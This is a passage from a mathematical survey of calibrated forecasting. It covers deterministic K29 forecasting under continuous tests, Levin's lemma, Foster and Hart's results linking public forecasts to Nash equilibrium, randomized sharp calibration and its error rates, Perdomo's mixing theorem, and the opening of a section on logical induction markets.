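Vovk and his co-authors used a bell-shaped weighting and found the zero by repeatedly halving the interval. The tent makes the proof easier to follow.

To see that the errors stay small, draw an interval of length δ around each past forecast. The weight Λ between two forecasts is the fraction of one interval that overlaps the other. Let V(x) be the total error on all days whose interval contains x, and let Q = (1/δ)∫V(x)² dx. Q is large if errors of the same sign pile up anywhere. Multiplying out the square shows that Q is the sum of Λ(p_s, p_t) times the product of the errors on days s and t, over all pairs of days. When a new day with forecast p and outcome y joins the record, Q therefore changes by

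2(y − p)S(p) + (y − p)².

K29 ensures that the first term is never positive, whatever the outcome. If the forecast is 1, then y − p is zero or negative and S(p) is zero or positive. If the forecast is 0, both signs are reversed. For any other forecast, S(p) = 0, so the term is zero. The second term is at most 1, so Q is at most T after T days.

Only the third case requires continuity. In that case S(0) is positive and S(1) is negative, and the forecaster needs a p between 0 and 1 where S is zero. The intermediate value theorem guarantees that one exists because the tent is continuous. With two sharp bins that meet at 1/2, S could be positive throughout the lower bin and negative throughout the upper one, without ever being zero. The adversary could then make the first term positive after any forecast.

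The bound on Q limits the error around every forecast c. S(c) is the average of V over the interval around c, so its square is at most Q. After T days |S(c)| is at most √T, and dividing by T gives an average weighted error of at most 1/√T, which is 0.01 after 10,000 days. The guarantee is weak for forecasts the forecaster seldom uses. A total error of 100 is negligible if 5,000 days had forecasts near c, but with only 200 such days the frequency could be off by up to 1/2.

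The proof doesn't require the forecast to be secret. The sign argument covers both outcomes, so an adversary gains nothing by hearing the forecast before choosing the outcome.

### K29 against the contrary rule

Let the tent have δ = 1/2, so that forecasts more than 1/2 apart do not affect each other. The first five days go as follows, with S(p) given on the interval that contains the forecast.

| Day | S(p) | Forecast | Weather | Error |
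|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | dry | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | rain | +1 |
| 3 | 1 − 2p | 1/2 | dry | −1/2 |
| 4 | 1 − 3p | 1/3 | rain | +2/3 |
| 5 | 19/9 − 13p/3 | 19/39 | rain | +20/39 |

On day 1 there are no past errors, so S(1) = 0 and the forecast is 1. On day 2 the error at 1 makes S(1) negative, but 0 is too far away to be affected, so S(0) = 0 and the forecast is 0. From day 3 on, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so the forecaster solves for the p between them where S(p) = 0.

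The next five forecasts are about 0.632, 0.497, 0.585, 0.499 and 0.563. After ten days, the average forecast is 0.51 and it has rained on five of the days. The sharp score is 0.65, because no forecast has repeated and each was wrong by at least 1/2.

The forecasts drift toward 1/2 because the errors can cancel only near there. Forecasts below 1/2 always leave large positive errors, and all others leave large negative ones. The pooled errors stay small only if low forecasts have high forecasts close by, which is possible only near 1/2. The share of days with forecasts more than any fixed distance from 1/2 therefore falls to zero. The forecasts do not approach 1/2 steadily, however. The eleventh is just above 1/2, and the twelfth drops to 0.42.

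Vovk and colleagues describe the same drift and conclude that no observer who reads the forecasts with finite precision can detect the failure. They also tried K29 on ordinary data, beginning with 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, then lingered around 0.5, the rate in the original tosses, as they rose during the ones.

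### K29 against a continuous response

K29 does better if the world also responds continuously to its forecasts, because then they can come true. In the earlier example of schools with varied cutoffs, the accurate dropout forecast was 0.48, but republishing the last observed rate led to swings between 0.3 and 0.6.

K29 also works when the outcome is a rate between 0 and 1. With the same tent as before, its forecasts are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.462, 0.495, 0.470, 0.487 and 0.476, which approach 0.48 from both sides. The forecaster does not need to know how schools respond, only what the dropout rate was after each forecast.

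Foster and Hart explain why this must happen. If the response is a fixed continuous function g, then all forecasts near c produce outcomes near g(c). If c and g(c) are far apart, these errors have the same sign and cannot cancel, so a smoothly calibrated procedure cannot keep making forecasts near c. Most of its forecasts must therefore be close to fixed points of g. This answers part of what the 1954 papers left open, at least when the forecast is a single number and the forecaster can publish it many times. It doesn't determine which fixed points the forecasts will be near if there are several.

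### More than two outcomes: Levin's lemma

Vovk and colleagues describe forecasting as a game against a bettor called Skeptic. When the forecast is p, Skeptic can buy tickets at a price of p that each pay 1 if it rains. Buying S(p) tickets earns S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and a negative S(p) means selling. If the forecasts are poor, some betting strategy will make Skeptic rich. Vovk and colleagues prove that if S(p) varies continuously with p, the forecaster can choose each forecast so that Skeptic never gains, whether or not it rains. The argument is the same as for K29.

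Leonid Levin had proved a more general result in the 1970s while studying what it means for a sequence to be random. Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, states it as follows. Let Ω be a compact metric space of outcomes. A test t assigns a number t(ω, P) ≥ 0 to each outcome ω and each probability distribution P over Ω. For every P, the average of t(ω, P) over outcomes ω drawn from P must be at most 1. The test must also be lower semicontinuous, which means that if distributions P₁, P₂, … tend to P and t(ω, Pₙ) ≤ c for all n, then t(ω, P) ≤ c, for any number c. Levin's lemma is that for every such test there is a P with t(ω, P) ≤ 1 for all ω.

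In betting terms, t(ω, P) is what Skeptic gets back on a one-dollar stake if ω happens. If P is correct, Skeptic gets back at most one dollar on average. By the lemma, the forecaster can announce a P for which no outcome gives Skeptic a profit. K29 is the case t(y, p) = 1 + a·S(p)(y − p), where a > 0 is small enough that t is never negative.

Vovk proves the lemma with a minimax theorem. Gács's *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space* (2005) uses the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz theorem, a result about overlapping sets. Suppose first that there are k outcomes. The distributions over them form a simplex, which is a line segment for two outcomes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner is the distribution that gives one outcome probability 1, and each edge or face contains the distributions that give positive probability only to the outcomes at its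 corners.

For each outcome i, let F(i) be the set of distributions P with t(i, P) ≤ 1. These are the forecasts at which Skeptic makes no profit if i happens. The sets have two properties.

- Each F(i) is closed, because t is lower semicontinuous.
- Each face lies inside the union of the sets F(i) for its own corners. If P is on the face, it uses only the outcomes at those corners, and t averages at most 1 under P. So t(i, P) ≤ 1 for at least one of them.

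The theorem is that closed sets with the second property have a point in common. This point P satisfies t(i, P) ≤ 1 for every outcome i, which proves the lemma for k outcomes.

With two outcomes, the theorem reduces to the fact that if two closed sets cover a line segment and each contains a different end, they overlap. For more outcomes, we cut the simplex into tiny simplices and label each corner with an outcome i that has positive probability there and whose set F(i) contains the corner. By Sperner's lemma, at least one tiny simplex has all k labels. As we make the cuts finer, a sequence of these fully labeled simplices shrinks to a single point. Since the sets F(i) are closed, they all contain that point.

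If Ω is infinite, as when an outcome is an endless sequence of wet and dry days, the argument shows that any finite number of the sets F(ω) have a common point. Because the space of distributions is compact, all the sets then have a point in common. The lemma can fail if Ω isn't compact. For example, any distribution over the natural numbers gives very little probability to numbers beyond some point, so a test can reject it whenever the outcome is that large.

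Levin applied the lemma to a universal test, which detects everything that any algorithmic test of this kind detects. The resulting P is called a neutral measure, and every sequence looks random under it. Canel (2026), in *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond*, describes an arms race between tests and measures, which Levin's result settled in favour of the measures.

A forecaster cannot use a neutral measure directly, because no program can compute one. If a program could, another program could use it to build a sequence in which each day's weather is whichever outcome the measure makes less likely, essentially following the contrary rule. The first n days would then have probability at most 1/2ⁿ, and a test that repeated the construction could reject the measure. K29 avoids this problem because it has to pass only one chosen continuous test, not all of them.

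The lemma also applies to experts who react to the forecast. In *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, Vovk (2007) considers a forecaster competing with K experts, some of whom adjust their advice after hearing the forecast. For instance, an expert who knows that people's forecasts tend to be too close to 0 or 1 could move each forecast toward 0.5. As long as the experts' advice varies continuously with the forecast, the forecaster's total squared error exceeds the best expert's by at most (ln K)/2. For 100 experts that is about 2.3, regardless of the number of days.

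### Foster and Hart's fixed-point version

Foster and Hart use a geometric version for forecasts that consist of several numbers. Let C be a compact convex set of forecasts, and let f be a continuous function that assigns a vector f(c) to each point c in C. Then C contains a point y such that f(y)·(x − y) ≤ 0 for every x in C. Either f(y) is zero, or y is on the boundary and f(y) points straight out of C.

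The proof maps each point c in C to the point of C nearest to c + f(c). This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it sends some point y to itself. Either the arrow f(y) has length zero, or it leads from y out of C to a point whose nearest point in C is y. In the second case, because C is convex, no x in C lies farther than y in the arrow's direction, as required.

For forecasting, let f(c) be the sum of past errors weighted by closeness to c. The theorem then gives a forecast y at which the new error x − y does not point in the same direction as the old ones, whatever the outcome x. The squared errors grow at most linearly, as in the proof for K29. On the interval from 0 to 1, the zero arrow and the two outward arrows correspond to K29's three cases.

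Their 2018 theorem gives a procedure that needs much less memory. For every ε > 0 and every L, there is a procedure that is smoothly calibrated to within ε and that

- is deterministic,
- stays calibrated when its forecasts leak,
- depends only on the last R days of the record, and in the same way on every date, and
- chooses all its forecasts from a finite grid.

The proof treats forecasting as a regression in which the forecast c is one of its own inputs. With a single weight function w, the method each day fits past outcomes with a combination of c and w(c), then publishes a c for which the fitted value equals c. Such a forecast exists by Brouwer's theorem, because the fitted value depends continuously on c. The regression method has a mean squared error nearly as low as that of any fixed combination chosen with hindsight. If the forecast errors were related to w(c), adding a small multiple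 of w(c) to every forecast would have noticeably reduced the squared error, contradicting that bound.

The full proof handles many weight functions at once. Rounding a forecast to the nearest grid point hardly changes the result of a continuous test, so using a finite grid adds little error. R and the grid both depend on ε, L and the number of quantities being forecast, and the theorem doesn't imply that R is small.

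### From public forecasts to Nash equilibrium

Players in a game are a natural example of people who hear a forecast and act on it. Suppose a group plays the same game every day. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy, which may be random, is a best reply to the others' strategies. In a correlated equilibrium, which is a looser condition, a referee draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own part, and nobody gains by disobeying. A traffic light, for example, coordinates drivers this way.

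In 1997 Foster and Vohra studied players who each make calibrated forecasts of the others' actions and play a best reply to those forecasts. Calibration in the sharp sense requires randomization, so each player draws forecasts at random and in private. Over time, the average frequencies of the combinations of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. The result concerns only averages, so play on any given day may be far from equilibrium.

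Foster and Hart replace the private forecasts with one deterministic, smoothly calibrated forecast that all players share. Each day it gives a probability distribution over each player's actions, and each player chooses a nearly best reply that varies continuously with the forecast. For any ε > 0, suitable settings keep play within ε of a Nash equilibrium on at least a fraction 1 − ε of days in the long run.

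After hearing forecast c, the players adopt a combination of strategies g(c). The forecasts stay smoothly calibrated even though everyone reacts to them, so c must be close to g(c) on most days, as with the dropout forecasts. Because g is continuous, g(c) is then close to g(g(c)). The strategies in use, g(c), are therefore nearly best replies to themselves, which makes them an approximate Nash equilibrium.

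In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. If the forecast is that both will probably show heads, the second player switches to tails and the forecast fails. Only a forecast near 50% heads for each player stays accurate after both players react to it, and exactly 50% for each is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Sharp calibration can't replace smooth calibration in this argument, because a public forecast would leak and private random forecasts would leave the players reacting to different numbers. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, but they must agree on a forecasting procedure or let something like a central statistics bureau publish the forecasts. Foster and Hart also note that a much cruder method gives the same result. The players step through a grid of strategy combinations until everyone signals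 that their own strategy is a good enough reply, then stay there. So the theorem is evidence that players can reach equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs, but not that they will do so quickly. Hazan and Kakade's *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012) shows that a fast general method for weak calibration would yield a fast method for finding approximate Nash equilibria, and few theorists expect such a method to exist.

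### How fast the error can shrink

For yes-or-no events, theorists now know the best possible rate. Computer scientists usually define the smooth calibration error as the largest total of f(p_t)(y_t − p_t) over T days, where f can be any function with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. This is weak calibration on a different scale. They also study the distance to calibration, which is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make the record perfectly calibrated. For Foster and Hart's alternating forecaster, changing every forecast to 50% would achieve this, and each forecast would move by only 0.0001.

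Perdomo and Recht show that K29 keeps the smooth calibration error to order √T if it uses Vovk's weighting, which covers all the functions f at once, instead of the tent. Qiao and Zheng proved in 2024 that a forecaster can also keep the distance to calibration to order √T. In 2025 Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave an explicit deterministic rule that keeps this distance to at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence. Over a million days, that is an average change of at most about 0.002 per forecast.

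Until recently it was unclear whether √T was the best possible. Qiao and Zheng found that a forecaster facing a fair coin can keep the total error to a power of log T by adjusting the forecasts slightly to offset earlier errors. This is far less than √T, even though the number of heads in T tosses typically misses T/2 by about √T. They also showed that a different adversary can force an error of order T^(1/3), which still left a wide gap between that bound and √T.

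Ji and Gu closed the gap in November 2026 with *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, and GPT-6 Astra contributed some of the proof ideas. Their adversary tracks D, the number of wet days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. It sets the chance of rain above 1/2 when D is positive and below 1/2 when D is negative. To bring D back toward zero, the forecaster must forecast above the chance of rain in the first case and below it in the second. The high forecasts are then too high and the low ones too low, and the function f(p) = 1/2 − p detects this error.

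If the forecaster doesn't correct D, it drifts until it reaches √T/3 or −√T/3. The adversary then makes every remaining day wet if D is positive, or dry if D is negative, so D can't move back toward zero. Either way, the expected smooth calibration error is at least (9/155)√T, or about 58 over a million days. The same bound holds if the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, and a bound of the same order holds for the distance to calibration.

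The lower bound applies to randomized forecasters whose forecasts stay secret until the weather is settled. The deterministic rule of 2025 reaches the same order even if everyone hears its forecasts first. So under a continuous test, secrecy and randomness can improve the rate by at most a constant factor. Sharp calibration is harder even with both, because an adversary can force a total error of order T^0.54389, which grows faster than √T.

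## When the forecast is random

No deterministic rule can pass the sharp test on every sequence, but a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that for every ε > 0, there is a randomized procedure whose expected calibration score is at most ε in the long run. This holds even if an adversary chooses the weather knowing everything except which forecast today's draw will produce.

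Many people did not believe the result. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), it came out as a technical report in 1991 but reached a journal only seven years later, after many editors had rejected it without review because it "cannot be true."

### Hedging between neighbours

Foster and Vohra's procedure now has simpler rivals. The simplest for yes-or-no events comes from Foster and Hart. The forecaster uses only the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 and keeps a running total for each grid point x,

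G(x) = r(x) − x·n(x),

where n(x) is the number of days with forecast x and r(x) is the number of those days that were wet. The gap G(x) is the excess of wet days over what the forecast implied. A forecaster who has said 40% on 50 days should have seen 20 wet ones. If it rained on 26 of them, G(0.4) = 6.

The gap cannot be negative at 0 or positive at 1, so somewhere along the grid it is either zero at a point or changes from positive to negative between two neighbouring points.

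- If some grid point has a gap of zero, forecast it.
- Otherwise, take two neighbours c₁ < c₂ with G(c₁) > 0 > G(c₂), and choose between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

K29, whose error function is continuous, never needs the second case.

Suppose the grid consists of multiples of 10%, and no gap is zero. The forecaster has said 40% on 50 days, of which 26 were wet, and 50% on 60 days, of which 27 were wet. The gaps are 6 and −3. The gap at 40% is twice as large, so the forecaster is half as likely to choose 40% as 50%, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

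Foster and Hart measure the record by S, the sum of the squared gaps over the grid. If the draw is 40% and it rains, the gap at 40% grows from 6 to 6.6, which adds 6.6² − 6² = 7.56 to S. The other cases work the same way.

| Forecast drawn | Probability | Change in S if it rains | Change in S if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1/3 | +7.56 | −4.64 |
| 50% | 2/3 | −2.75 | +3.25 |
| Average | | +0.69 | +0.62 |

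The adversary would like rain if the forecast is 40% and a dry day if it is 50%, but he has to pick the same weather for both. Whichever he picks, the decrease in calibration error at one forecast nearly cancels the increase at the other. A forecaster who announced 40% without randomizing would let him add 7.56, and one who announced 50% would let him add 3.25.

In general, if a is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, the expected change in S is about

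2p₁G(c₁)(a − c₁) + 2p₂G(c₂)(a − c₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two forecasts. (The exact change also includes the expected square of today's error, which is at most 1.) Because of the way the forecaster chose the probabilities, p₁G(c₁) + p₂G(c₂) = 0. The terms with a therefore cancel, leaving 2p₁G(c₁)(c₂ − c₁), which doesn't depend on the weather and is small because c₂ − c₁ is only 1/N. In the example it is 2 · (1/3) · 6 · 0.1 = 0.4.

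The small expected increases in S add up over time, so we need to bound their effect on the calibration score. No gap can exceed √S, so the expected increase each day is at most about 2√S/N. √S therefore grows by at most about 1/N per day, and after a long record of T days, S is at most of order (T/N)². If the squares of N + 1 gaps sum to S, their sizes sum to at most √((N + 1)S), which is at most of order T/√N. Dividing by T gives a calibration score of at most order 1/√N.

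Foster and Hart do better by using the average error G(x)/n(x) in place of the gap. In the example, the average errors are 0.12 and −0.05, so the probability of forecasting 40% falls from 1/3 to 5/17. With this change, the expected score is at most 1/(2N) in the long run, or 0.05 on a grid of tenths. No procedure on that grid can guarantee a lower score, because if it rains each day with probability 5%, the closest forecasts are 0% and 10%, and both are five points off.

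Anyone with the record can work out that today's forecast will be 40% or 50%, and on a finer grid the two possibilities could be 46.6% and 46.7%. The only thing the adversary doesn't know is which side of the boundary the forecast will fall on. The adversary needs to know this to follow the contrary rule, which calls for opposite weather on the two sides.

### The minimax proof

Hart found a short proof of the general theorem in 1995, during a lecture by Foster in Jerusalem. The proof begins by assuming that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then compute the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest of N grid points, 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on up to (2N − 1)/(2N).

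Two errors remain.

- Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N).
- Luck makes the number of wet days differ from the sum of their probabilities. Over n days with the same forecast, the expected difference is at most √n/2. The total over all forecasts is largest when the forecaster uses each of them equally often, on T/N days. It is then N · √(T/N)/2 = √(NT)/2, or √(N/T)/2 per day. If T is at least N³, this is at most 1/(2N).

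Together they make the expected score at most 1/N. A thousand days are enough for a score of 0.1, and a million for 0.01.

This shows only that for every strategy of the adversary, there is a forecaster who does well against it. The theorem requires a single forecaster who does well against all of them. Swapping "for every" and "there is" is usually a fallacy. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 justifies the swap in a game where two players each have finitely many strategies and may randomize among them. If the number of days and the grid are fixed, forecasting is such a game, and Foster and Vohra's theorem follows.

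The proof fails if the forecaster is not allowed to randomize. In matching pennies, a player can beat either of the opponent's choices, but no single choice beats both. Likewise, every deterministic forecasting rule fails to stay calibrated on some sequence.

Hart's argument uses almost nothing specific to calibration. *Calibeating* (2022) lists several generalizations to other tests, which a forecaster can also pass while knowing nothing about the weather. It also adds a rival whose forecast the forecaster hears before making their own each day. By using a separate set of forecasts for each number the rival might give, the forecaster can be calibrated and also have a lower mean squared error than the rival. The difference is roughly the rival's calibration score, computed with squared errors.

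### How fast the sharp score can fall

Hart's bound says that the average error K is at most 1/N after T = N³ days, so the total error T·K is at most of order T^(2/3). Foster and Vohra obtained the same rate. A finer grid would reduce the rounding error, but it would leave fewer days for each forecast and so increase the error due to chance. The two errors balance at about T^(1/3) grid points.

For more than twenty years, the best upper bound was T^(2/3) and the best lower bound was √T, which follows from random variation alone if the weather is a series of fair coin tosses. Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021. In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) reduced the upper bound to T^(2/3 − ε), for some small, unspecified ε, and raised the lower bound to T^0.54389. Their lower bound holds even if the adversary has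 to ignore all past forecasts.

Forecasting can be translated into a game on a row of cells, adapted from one that Qiao and Valiant invented. In each round, one player points at an empty cell. The other player may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right, and then writes a plus or a minus in it. The first player wants many signs on the board at the end, and the second wants few.

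Each cell represents a forecast. A plus means that it has rained too often after that forecast, and a minus means that it has rained too rarely. Pointing at a cell represents setting today's chance of rain near that value. Suppose a plus lies farther to the right, at a forecast above today's chance. If the forecaster repeats that forecast today, the expected rain is less than the forecast implies, which reduces the old excess. The game represents this correction by having the second player erase the plus. The signs that remain represent errors that the forecaster has had no opportunity to correct.

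The second player can keep their number down by exploiting lopsided play. If the first player fills the left half of the row and then moves to the right half, the second player can erase every minus on the left. The second player can then write more minuses, and so fewer pluses, on the right. Dai and Fishelson simplified this strategy enough to calculate an exponent in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (October 2026), and proved an upper bound of order T^0.662942288.

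Both upper bounds rely on Hart's minimax step, which proves that a forecaster exists without giving an efficient way to compute the forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) supplies an algorithm. The minimax proof assumes the forecaster knows the chance of rain, so the algorithm estimates that chance and uses a second layer to correct for errors in the estimates. Its running time grows like T^(7/2) log T, which is polynomial but far too slow for a long record.

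Over a million days, ignoring constant factors, the best possible total error is between about 1,800 and 9,500. The old upper bound was 10,000, so the numerical improvement has been small so far. Smooth calibration has no such gap between its upper and lower bounds, since Ji and Gu settled its rate at √T, or 1,000 over the same million days.

### Smearing the test

The neighbour procedure looks like K29 with a coin toss added, and the two are related. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives randomized forecasting from continuous forecasting.

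Vovk again uses the bettor Skeptic, who gains S(ω, p) if the forecast is p and the outcome is ω. Skeptic's bets must be fair, meaning that the average gain is at most zero if p is the true distribution. A sharp test corresponds to a bet whose gain jumps as p changes, so Levin's lemma does not apply. Vovk handles such bets in four steps.

1. Choose a collection of forecasts p₁, p₂, … so closely spaced that every possible forecast is near at least one of them.
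2. Give each pᵢ a weight fᵢ(p) that varies continuously with p and is zero unless p is near pᵢ. At every p the weights add up to 1.
3. Replace Skeptic's bet by the smeared bet S*(ω, p) = Σ fᵢ(p)·S(ω, pᵢ), which is continuous in p. It is also nearly fair. The bet at pᵢ is fair under pᵢ, so under a distribution p close to pᵢ it gains at most some small δ on average.
4. Apply Levin's lemma to S* − δ. It gives a forecast p* with S*(ω, p*) ≤ δ for every outcome ω.

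The forecaster announces one of the nearby forecasts pᵢ, drawn with probability fᵢ(p*), rather than p* itself. Skeptic's expected gain is then Σ fᵢ(p*)·S(ω, pᵢ). This equals S*(ω, p*), the gain from the smeared bet, so it is at most δ.

In the worked example, a straight line between the gaps of 6 at 40% and −3 at 50% crosses zero at about 46.7%. If the test were continuous, the forecaster could announce that number. Because the test is sharp, they instead announce 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, which also averages about 46.7%.

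In Vovk's construction, the forecasts in each day's draw can be as close together as the forecaster likes, and there never need to be more of them than there are possible outcomes, so two are enough for rain. Foster and Hart show similarly that when a forecast consists of m numbers, a draw among m + 1 neighbouring grid points is enough. Finding those points requires a fixed-point theorem. The minimax theorem also gives a suitable draw and requires only linear programming, but the draw can involve as many as m + 3 points, which may lie far apart.

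The draw must be truly random. Vovk makes this explicit by treating the random number generator as another player in the game and letting the forecaster bet against it at fair odds. His forecaster can ensure that Skeptic's capital never exceeds the forecaster's own capital by more than a small chosen percentage. So if Skeptic becomes rich, the forecaster does too, which means the supposedly random draws followed a pattern that someone could bet on.

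### When the adversary sees the draw

Randomizing the forecast doesn't help if the adversary sees the draw and applies the contrary rule to it. In the worked example, he would make it rain after a draw of 40% and keep it dry after a draw of 50%. S would then grow by 4.69 on average, rather than by less than 0.7 when the draw is hidden.

Foster and Hart compare this to an ordinary two-player game. In matching pennies, tossing the coin is the best strategy, but only if the opponent cannot see how it landed. An optimal deterministic strategy remains optimal even when the opponent knows it. K29 is such a strategy, so its guarantee still holds when its forecasts are published.

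| Forecast | Can the forecaster guarantee sharp calibration? | Can the forecaster guarantee continuous calibration? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | No. The contrary rule keeps the score at 1/2 or more. | Yes. K29 achieves it even if everyone hears the forecast first. |
| Random, with the draw hidden until the outcome is settled | Yes, to within any chosen ε, in expectation. | Yes. The score under a continuous test is never higher than the sharp score, and K29 also works. |
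| Random, with the draw visible | No. The adversary applies the contrary rule to the number drawn. | Yes. The forecaster can put all the probability on K29's forecast. |

The last row covers most of the forecasts that change what they predict. A bank's depositors, for example, react to the published number, whatever other numbers the forecaster might have drawn. Foster and Vohra's theorem applies when the audience learns the forecast too late to act on it or, as with ordinary weather, cannot influence the outcome. It cannot guarantee sharp calibration for public forecasts of bank failures or elections. For those, the forecaster needs either a continuous response or a continuous test.

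### Mixing past rules

With a continuous test, randomness is useful even when the draw is public, though for a different reason. K29 stays calibrated over a long record by varying its forecasts, but an agency may want to stop learning at some point and publish a fixed rule. If the response jumps, as at the school that helps every pupil above a cutoff, there may be no single forecast the agency can keep using. It can instead draw at random from all its past forecasts.

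Perdomo turned this idea into a theorem. A case has features x, such as a pupil's grades and attendance. The predictor publishes a forecast p, then an outcome y between 0 and 1 follows, and its distribution may depend on x and p in any way. A test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, and the predictor passes if the expected value of c(x, p)(p − y) is close to zero. Because c can depend on x, a test can check a particular group, such as pupils with low attendance.

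The construction starts from an online algorithm, which chooses a deterministic rule fₜ in each round t and then observes a case and its outcome. For every test c in a finite set C, the algorithm must keep the total of c(xₜ, pₜ)(pₜ − yₜ) over n rounds within some bound B(n), even against an adversary who sees each forecast. Run it on n real cases and store the rules f₁, …, fₙ. For each new case, pick one of the stored rules at random, all with equal probability, and publish its forecast. With probability at least 1 − δ over the n cases, the resulting predictor satisfies

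|E[c(x, p)(p − y)]| ≤ B(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

for every c in C, where |C| is the number of tests.

The proof is short because the outcome depends only on the features and the published forecast, not on when or how the predictor arrived at that forecast. A new case that gets rule fᵢ therefore behaves, on average, like the case in round i. Averaging over the random choice of rule gives the average expected result of the n rounds. The first term of the bound limits the error that actually occurred in those rounds, and the second allows for chance differences between the actual and expected error. The proof does not depend on how the responses to different forecasts compare, so the response can jump any number of times and by any amount. Nearly all earlier results on retraining in performative prediction required the response to change gradually.

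For K29, B(n) can be √(n|C|). With ten tests, a million cases and δ = 5%, the whole bound is about 0.012. The drawback is that the agency has to keep every past rule. Perdomo also shows that no method can improve on the rate of 1/√n in general, because even the error in estimating the bias of a coin that ignores forecasts shrinks no faster than that.

Perdomo's approach still needs continuity, because the theorem only converts one guarantee into another, and the online algorithm has to provide the first. That algorithm is deterministic and plays against someone who sees its forecasts, so the contrary rule defeats it under a sharp test. Perdomo's guarantees for K29 therefore require every test to be continuous in the forecast. The 1954 papers on elections and prices instead required the world's response to the forecast to be continuous, whereas Perdomo allows that response to jump.

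### A response that jumps over the diagonal

Perdomo's own example makes the difference easy to see. There are no features, and publishing p gives the event probability

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 1/2, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 1/2.

No forecast is a fixed point, since each is off by exactly 0.01. The predictor can instead randomize, publishing 1/2 or 1/2 + α with equal probability for some small α. If α is 0.001, the forecasts are 50% and 50.1%, and the event happens 51% of the time after the first and 49.1% of the time after the second. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 50.05%.

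For a test c, the expected value of c(p)(y − p) is

0.005 · (c(1/2) − c(1/2 + α)).

If c is continuous, the error goes to zero as α does. If c never changes faster than a rate L, the error is at most 0.005·L·α. With L = 10 and α = 0.001, that is 0.00005. We have to know how steep the tests can be before choosing α, because for any fixed α, some continuous tests are steep enough to distinguish the two forecasts.

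The sharp score, by contrast, tends to 0.01 in the long run however small α is, and no other choice of forecasts would change it. A single sharp test is enough to show this. Let c be 1 for forecasts up to 1/2 and −1 for higher ones. Then c(p)(g(p) − p) is 0.01 at every p, so every predictor, random or not, has an error of 0.01 on this test. Perdomo's introduction states the result for all bounded tests, which this example contradicts, but his formal theorem and its proof cover only tests that are continuous in the forecast. (Passing them does not make the mixture a good predictor, as its squared error is close to the worst possible here.)

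An error of one percentage point would bother few people, but larger jumps produce larger errors. At the school with the cutoff at 0.5, a predictor could give a random third of the pupils a forecast of 50.1% and the rest 50%. It would pass any continuous test that pools the two numbers, even though the 50% forecast is 10 points too low and the 50.1% forecast is about 20 points too high.

Whether that matters depends on who uses the forecasts. Foster and Hart argue that a continuous test gives up little of practical value, because people who are nearly indifferent between two actions can switch gradually. For instance, they can take an umbrella with a probability that rises with the forecast, so 50% and 50.1% lead to almost the same behavior. But the school gives help at 50.1% and none at 50%, and the test pools those two forecasts.

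## Logical inductors: beliefs set by a market with continuous traders

A forecaster can face questions about its own forecasts as well as about outside events such as rain, votes and dropout rates. Questions about its own forecasts come up naturally in the study of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, the definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is even, and anyone with a computer can work it out, but until they do, 50% is a sensible probability.

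Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about provable statements. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A true statement about a digit of π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can meet this standard, even for Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose a program assigned probability 1 to every theorem, and its probabilities added up correctly for sentences that the axioms show to be incompatible. It could then go through all sentences in order, accepting each one or its negation, whichever kept the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The result would be a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which no program can produce, by Gödel's incompleteness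 theorem.

A program can still start with rough probabilities and improve them, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that does so. Each day the algorithm assigns probabilities to a finite list of sentences, while a slower process supplies it with proved theorems. Because the algorithm is a program, sentences of arithmetic can describe its output, and one of them means "today's probability of this sentence is below 1/2." That sentence is true exactly when its forecast is below 1/2, so it follows the contrary rule without an adversary.

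### A market in sentences

The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%.

- The deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
- The market sets a price for every sentence each day.
- A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy each day, in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices up to and including today's into numbers of shares to buy or sell. It must be continuous in the prices.

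Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so a trader's shares are valued in each plausible world. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence true or false, obeys the rules for "and," "or" and "not," and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above.

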